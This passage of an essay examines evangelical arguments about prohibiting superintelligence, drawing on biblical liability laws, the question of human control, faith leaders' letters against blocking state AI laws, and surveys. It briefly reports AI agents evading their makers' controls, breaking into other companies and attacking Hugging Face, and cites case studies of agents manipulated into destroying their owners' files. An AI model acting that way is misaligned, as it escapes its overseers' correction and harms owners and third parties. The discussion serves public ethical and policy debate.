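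Rabbi Nevins (2019), in *From Mishpatim to MobileEye*, explains that Jewish law relies heavily on reasonable expectation when an ox that has never gored injures someone. An owner can reasonably expect an ordinary ox to be docile, but the Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, treats a lion or a bear as dangerous from the start because of the kind of animal it is. A defender of the companies building superintelligence could compare them to the owner of an ox that has never gored, since no superintelligence has yet existed to hurt anyone. But researchers at leading AI companies have warned that AI could kill everyone, so those companies can hardly claim that they expected superintelligence to be docile.

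Deuteronomy 22:8 is a better guide to what people must do before any accident. It requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet, or low wall, around the flat roof so that nobody falls off.

Dyer (2026), who teaches theology at Dallas Theological Seminary, applies this law to AI in *AI and the Protestant Vision of Spirituality, Work, and Technology*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the conditional prohibition, published the essay. His "AI parapets" include models that refuse harmful requests, safety tests before release and strong laws. He puts the burden on those with the power to build. But after reports of AI agents evading their makers' controls and breaking into other companies, he doubts that people can still trust companies to build their own parapets.

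Dyer does not ask for a ban. In AI and Faith's *9 Bible Verses on Artificial Intelligence*, he takes the command's opening words, "when you build", as encouragement to build. Yet in his essay he suggests that being able to build higher does not oblige anyone to, "especially when usefulness and safety cannot be balanced". An architect whose design left no room for a parapet would have to change it. This reasoning comes close to a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, since it rules out an unsafe version but leaves the builder free to find a safe one.

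The parapet law also has limits as a guide. A parapet makes a fall less likely, but a determined person can still climb over it. The law supports a duty to take serious precautions, and people can disagree about how reliable the control of a superintelligence would have to be, though the standard should be higher when the possible harm is greater.

### Three machines

A self-driving car whose makers set its choices in advance raises the fewest problems. Its makers stay responsible for those choices, as Bartlett argued, and they can test the car, estimate how often it fails, and correct or recall it.

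A driver using automated features may have less control than the manufacturer supposes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, whose expectations did not match reality and who followed the operating rules inconsistently. It argues that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. By that standard, a manufacturer could not escape blame for a crash just by naming the driver as the person responsible.

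A manufacturer that knows of a danger and ignores it is like the warned owner of the ox. LeFebvre's example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank Ford knew was dangerous in rear-end collisions. Ford eventually recalled the car, and no general ban on cars was needed, but a recall works only if the machine cannot resist it.

The accountability argument gives no reason to forbid a superintelligence that obeys people and that they can stop, because someone can direct it and answer for it. Supporters of a conditional prohibition could let the ban end if their other conditions were met. Supporters of permanent refusal would still object, for reasons such as dominion or idolatry.

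Accountability would still restrict how people used the obedient machine. It could assist pastors and parents but not replace them, by the standard of an article in Dignitas, the journal of the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity. People would also need real control over it. The Alabama Baptists asked that people be able to "understand, test, and govern" AI, which requires more than an off switch.

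The Adventist Trans-European Division's article describes superhuman autonomous systems as uncontrollable "by nature". If that is right, nobody will ever build one that humans can control, and a ban that applies only until someone does would in effect be permanent.

The argument was meant to exclude a superintelligence that nobody can stop. The best objection in this case is to the premise that nobody could foresee what the machine would do. A nurse cannot take back a vaccine she has given a child, but she can answer for giving it because trials have shown what it does. A superintelligence might likewise be impossible to stop but reliably harmless.

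Evidence of how an unstoppable superintelligence would behave is hard to get. Researchers can halt a vaccine trial if volunteers fall ill, but nobody could halt a trial of such a machine. Its makers would need near certainty about its behaviour, from theory or from tests on weaker systems, before they switched it on.

The table separates accountability that concerns only blame from accountability that includes a duty of control, because the two lead to different answers about whether a machine nobody can stop is forbidden.

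| Position | Self-driving car with choices set in advance | Superintelligence that obeys and that people can stop | Superintelligence that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability as blame | Allowed; makers answer for its choices | Allowed; makers and users answer for it | Not forbidden in advance; makers are guilty of the harm it does |
| Accountability with a duty of control | Allowed if makers test and correct it | Allowed while human control is real | Forbidden |
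| Conditional prohibition | Allowed | Forbidden until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Forbidden |
| Permanent refusal | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No ban needed | Allowed under ordinary law | Allowed under ordinary law | No special ban; some doubt that it will ever exist |

The duty of control is therefore narrower than the conditional prohibition. It forbids building machines that people cannot stop, but does not make public support a condition for building others. Because the duty is moral, a legal ban also requires the claim that governments should enforce it. LeFebvre supports part of that claim by arguing that Israel's building and health codes show that God expects communities to adopt common rules against accidental harm, though he does not discuss AI.

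### What evidence about control would change

Evangelicals who think accountability forbids superintelligence should change their minds if engineers could reliably stop systems more capable than themselves, including systems with a reason to resist. Success with weak systems would count for less, because the same methods may fail on stronger ones.

Anyone who thinks that naming a responsible human is enough should be troubled if AI becomes harder to correct as it grows more capable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) already provides some evidence that naming an owner does not secure obedience. In its case studies, people could get AI agents to act against their owners' interests, for example by destroying files, and the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. These agents were far short of superintelligence, and the findings show that control is weak now without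 showing that it is impossible.

Other evangelicals have left the question open. The Dignitas article asks whether developers should keep pursuing AGI when its abilities might become too great to control, but does not answer. It does call appropriate safeguards "ethically necessary". Anyone who agrees would have to oppose building the machine if they learned that no safeguard would work.

Evidence about whether people can control superhuman AI would not persuade those who support refusing permanently to build it. It would also do little to persuade those who doubt that superintelligence is possible, because they would need evidence about what machines can do.

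Until better evidence arrives, the two biblical laws suggest different starting points. If an ox has no history of goring, its owner may leave it unconfined until he has reason to think it dangerous. A builder, however, must put a parapet on a house before anyone falls. The parapet law is the better model for a machine whose first serious accident could be irreversible. Steven VanderLeest, who writes on Christian ethics for engineers and was interviewed by LeFebvre, argues similarly that the more powerful a technology is, the harder it is to predict every way it can go wrong, and the more society needs to regulate it.

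## What evangelical groups ask of government and what believers think

Evangelical organisations have asked the US government to protect children and workers from AI, to respect human dignity and to let the states write their own rules. Neither the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) nor the ERLC appears to have asked for a law against superintelligence. Surveys suggest that most evangelicals would accept such a law, but no pollster seems to have published their answers to a direct question about it.

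### The letters on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025, the day after Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published their letter to Trump, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. A later version would have let states regulate AI only if they gave up federal money for broadband and for using AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*.

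The Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, asked the leaders of both houses in a letter on 23 June to remove the measure. The signers called the broadband condition "coercion". They argued that states had often led in protecting the public, and that blocking state laws would leave large technology companies to decide how AI was governed.

As president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), Walter Kim signed the appeal to defend state AI laws. Gabriel and Jeanette Salguero signed for the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, and Stephanie Summers for the Center for Public Justice, a Christian policy group. An imam and the two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government also signed. One signer's organisation is marked as listed only to identify him, but Kim's is not. The NAE also says that it joined the appeal itself, and it invited readers to write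 to Congress. It therefore committed itself as a body to defending state AI laws, whereas only its president has endorsed the ban on superintelligence.

The signers wanted a strong federal framework as well as state laws. They named three harms it should prevent: online environments that prey on children, AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, and opaque algorithms that exploit workers. They did not mention superintelligence or the loss of human control. They described AI as a tool to use wisely, like fire, language and law, and told Congress that its task was "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos".

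The signers set out what a federal framework should contain, and a limit on superintelligence would have fit there, although a letter about one clause in a budget bill did not need to cover every danger.

The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*. Faith leaders wrote to Congress again on 24 November. MacKenzie counts 43 signers, led by a coalition called Word & Wisdom, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*.

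They reused most of the June text, including the list of harms and the line about not halting progress. Kim and the Salgueros signed again. New signers included many rabbis, an editor at the pastors' ministry 9Marks, and Mat Staver, founder of the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel. Defending state laws attracted some religious conservatives who had not signed in June.

Superintelligence was missing again, although Kim had signed the call for a prohibition only a month earlier. The drafters may have wanted to reuse a text that people had already agreed on. But Kim evidently did not make the ban a condition of his support, and a coalition this broad might have lost signers if he had.

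The dispute over state laws indirectly affects superintelligence. If Congress had blocked state regulation for ten years, no state could have prohibited superintelligence or required tests of it during that time. The faith leaders helped preserve the states' power to do so, whether or not they had this in mind. But one state's prohibition would achieve little, since a company could move its laboratory to another state.

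The White House continued to favour a single national policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The order expressed concern that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and directed officials to draft recommendations for Congress. When the recommendations appeared in March, a commentator in The Washington Stand's *AI Has Been Framed by the Feds. Do We Just Step Aside?* (2026) complained that the federal government wanted "to prop the door wide open" for AI. The publication belongs to the Family Research Council, which usually sides with Republicans.

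### What the ERLC asks for

The ERLC signed neither letter, but it may still have opposed the moratorium and lobbied against it in other ways. Its published requests on AI have been much less specific than the faith leaders'.

As the ERLC's acting president, Brent Leatherwood asked President Biden to consult faith leaders on AI and to include an evangelical on government committees, according to ChurchLeaders' *ERLC Issues Urgent Call to Biden Regarding Religious Liberty and Artificial Intelligence*. Moore and Rodriguez later asked Trump for an advisory council with a similar role. After the Southern Baptist resolution of 2023, the ERLC (2023) urged members of Congress in a letter to "proactively assess and develop policy solutions" that affirm the God-given dignity of human beings.

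AI is still on the agency's list. Arkansas Baptist's *ERLC issues 2026 public policy agenda* gives 19 highlights from the ERLC's priorities for the year, including support for "efforts to shape" AI in ways that emphasise human dignity. The ERLC is blunter about other subjects on the list, supporting efforts to ban pornography, seeking federal restrictions on abortion and opposing any expansion of marijuana.

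The agency explains its position in *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity*, a short policy brief based on the 2019 statement and the 2023 resolution. The brief says that human dignity must be at the centre of any AI regulation. It does not name a bill, although the ERLC names bills on other subjects, such as a congressional resolution against assisted suicide and an act to protect women and children in Central America. A senator could not tell from the brief how Southern Baptists wanted him to vote on the moratorium, since supporters and opponents could both say that they were protecting human dignity.

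The vagueness probably comes from the 2023 resolution, since the agency cannot easily turn a request for care and discernment into a demand for a particular law.

The 2026 agenda is weak evidence of Evan Lenow's intentions. The ERLC issued it under an interim president, Gary Hollingsworth, before Lenow took office and before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Lenow's first agenda, for 2027, will be better evidence of whether the agency's view has changed.

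### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026), from the evangelical outlet CBN News, reported on 14 September that the executives agreed AI was developing dangerously fast, and that Democratic and Republican leaders had promised to look more closely at the dangers. Russell Moore published his column two days later.

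The NAE and the ERLC do not appear to have taken a position on the executives' calls. Moore wrote for himself, and Kim published his article on regulation in July, before the executives spoke. The closest thing to an institutional response came from Alabama Baptists, who asked in November that AI develop no faster than people can govern it, though it is unclear whether they had the executives in mind. No evangelical body seems to have supported or opposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence, including the one that British MPs and peers want.

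This silence is partly procedural, since Southern Baptist messengers could not have voted on the subject before their June 2027 meeting. The NAE's silence is harder to explain, because its president had already endorsed something stronger than a slowdown. The NAE may have been reluctant to speak for 40 denominations that had never discussed the matter.

The NAE can act quickly. It joined the June 2025 letter about a month after the House vote. Higgins wrote in October 2026 that the Christian community "appears poised to put its stamp on AI early", but so far evangelical organisations have done this mainly through statements of principle and the dispute over state laws. If Congress voted on prohibiting superintelligence, the NAE would have to decide whether it shares Kim's position.

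### What churchgoers worry about

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the only AI survey that bears on these questions and gives separate figures for evangelicals. The online survey, conducted from 2 to 7 September 2025, covered 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. Of the whole sample, 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity," about half of them strongly, while 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure.

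Among those who met Lifeway's criteria for evangelical belief, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of the others. Of the evangelicals, 40% saw nothing wrong with their pastor using AI to prepare sermons, compared with 49% of the others.

The 61% figure has been widely cited. Lifeway printed it with the Brentwood Statement, and it is a good reason to write a guide for ministers, but it is not evidence about support for a ban on superintelligence. A deacon who fears that chatbots will give teenagers bad theology might still want America to build the most powerful AI it can. His neighbour would count as unconcerned if she were sure that no machine can harm the church, because Christ promised to preserve it, even if she wanted superintelligence banned because it could kill her grandchildren.

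Churchgoers' worries may also have grown or changed since the survey. Lifeway asked its questions six weeks before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its call for a prohibition, and almost a year before the Hugging Face attack and the executives' warnings.

Of the respondents, 42% would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI and 43% would not. Men were more likely than women to value one (51% to 34%). Many pastors may not feel ready to preach one. According to The Baptist Paper, Lifeway also found that 10% of Protestant pastors use AI regularly, 32% are experimenting with it, 18% deliberately avoid it and 20% ignore it. Many believers have therefore probably formed their opinions about superintelligence without much help from sermons.

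### What the wider public says

FLI has polled more directly on superintelligence, but it did not survey evangelicals specifically. In its October 2025 poll, 64% of US adults said superintelligence should not be built, at least for now, and nearly half of that group said it should never be built.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that likely voters in the online survey published with the Pro-Human AI Declaration backed the prohibition, with both of its conditions, by 69% to 9%. The remaining 22% presumably had no firm view.

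The wording helps explain such a lopsided result. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and few want something dangerous built before scientists think it is safe. The question left out possible drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or a Chinese laboratory continuing the work. FLI also campaigns for the ban and took the question from the declaration. None of this makes the result false, but support might shrink once people heard opponents' arguments.

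Even more of these voters supported control and accountability. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand and override AI systems, 83% that operators must be able to shut down powerful ones promptly, and 77% that people should be able to find out who is responsible when AI causes harm. Evangelical institutions also call for accountability far more often than for a ban, which they hardly mention. The gap was much smaller among voters, whose support for a ban was only eight points below their support for knowing who is responsible.

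The Institute for Family Studies has polled voters on AI regulation. It, too, has a stake in the results, having warned against blocking state laws and endorsed FLI's declaration. In June 2025 it found 55% of voters against the moratorium and 18% for it. Its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported 57% against putting a similar measure in the defence bill and 19% in favour. In both polls, most voters agreed with the NAE's position on this subject.

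The institute surveyed 6,200 voters in another poll, published in January 2026. The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate* (2026) reported that 71% had a negative view of how AI would affect society. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, most wanted strong regulation and penalties for companies whose AI causes harm, and would vote against candidates over the issue. The institute says it worded the questions as neutrally as it could.

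The table gives the details of each survey in order of date.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Blocking state AI laws | 55% opposed, 18% in favour, 27% unsure |
| Lifeway Research | 2–7 September 2025 | 1,200 Protestant churchgoers | Concern about AI's influence on Christianity | 61% concerned; 67% of those with evangelical beliefs |
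| Future of Life Institute | Released October 2025 | US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once it is confirmed safe and controllable |
| Institute for Family Studies | November 2025 | US voters | Blocking state AI laws through the defence bill | 57% opposed, 19% in favour |
| Institute for Family Studies | Published January 2026 | 6,200 US voters | AI's effect on society | 71% negative |
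| Future of Life Institute | 19–20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |

### Whether leaders are ahead of their members

None of these surveys gives evangelicals' views on whether anyone should build superintelligence, and Pew, Gallup, AP-NORC and the Christian research firm Barna do not seem to have published such a figure either. The general polls still allow a rough estimate.

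According to Pew, evangelicals are 23% of US adults. If they are the same share of likely voters, and half of them agreed with the prohibition in FLI's February poll, then about 75% of other voters must have agreed to bring the total to 69%. Most evangelicals could therefore be against it or undecided only if their support was at least about 25 points lower than other voters'.

A gap that wide is possible but unlikely. Politics could produce some of it, since evangelicals lean Republican and Trump dislikes restrictions on AI. But in FLI's poll, 73% of Trump voters chose a future with humans in charge over one with fast, lightly regulated development, only 16 points below the share of Harris voters who did. A quarter of evangelicals are Democrats or lean Democratic, which should narrow any political gap further. Religion may even have the opposite effect, because evangelicals in Lifeway's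 survey were more worried about AI than other Protestant churchgoers, though about a different danger.

Most evangelicals would therefore probably agree with Kim and Moore if a pollster read them the terms of the ban. The two men seem to go well beyond what most evangelical institutions have been willing to ask of government. The ERLC probably asks for less than Southern Baptists would accept.

Some evangelicals may believe that superhuman AI should never be built, although no known church body has adopted that view and very few evangelical writers defend it. In an FLI poll, three in ten US adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Even if evangelicals were only half as likely to think so, about one in seven of them would hold this view. Their reasons might have little to do with Babel or dominion, since people can also oppose superintelligence because they fear for their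 jobs or distrust the companies.

People can tell a pollster they support a ban without feeling strongly enough to ask a senator for one. The voters who told the Institute for Family Studies that AI could affect their vote were thinking about regulation and liability, and nobody has shown that evangelicals would change their vote over superintelligence. An NAE official could reasonably hesitate to use the association's influence to seek a ban that its members approve of but rarely think about.

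A better survey would use the answer choices from FLI's October poll with people who pass Lifeway's test of evangelical belief. It would also include a follow-up question for those who chose "never" about whether they would change their minds if engineers proved they could control a superintelligence. The October poll cannot separate a settled moral objection from a strong doubt that superintelligence will ever be safe.
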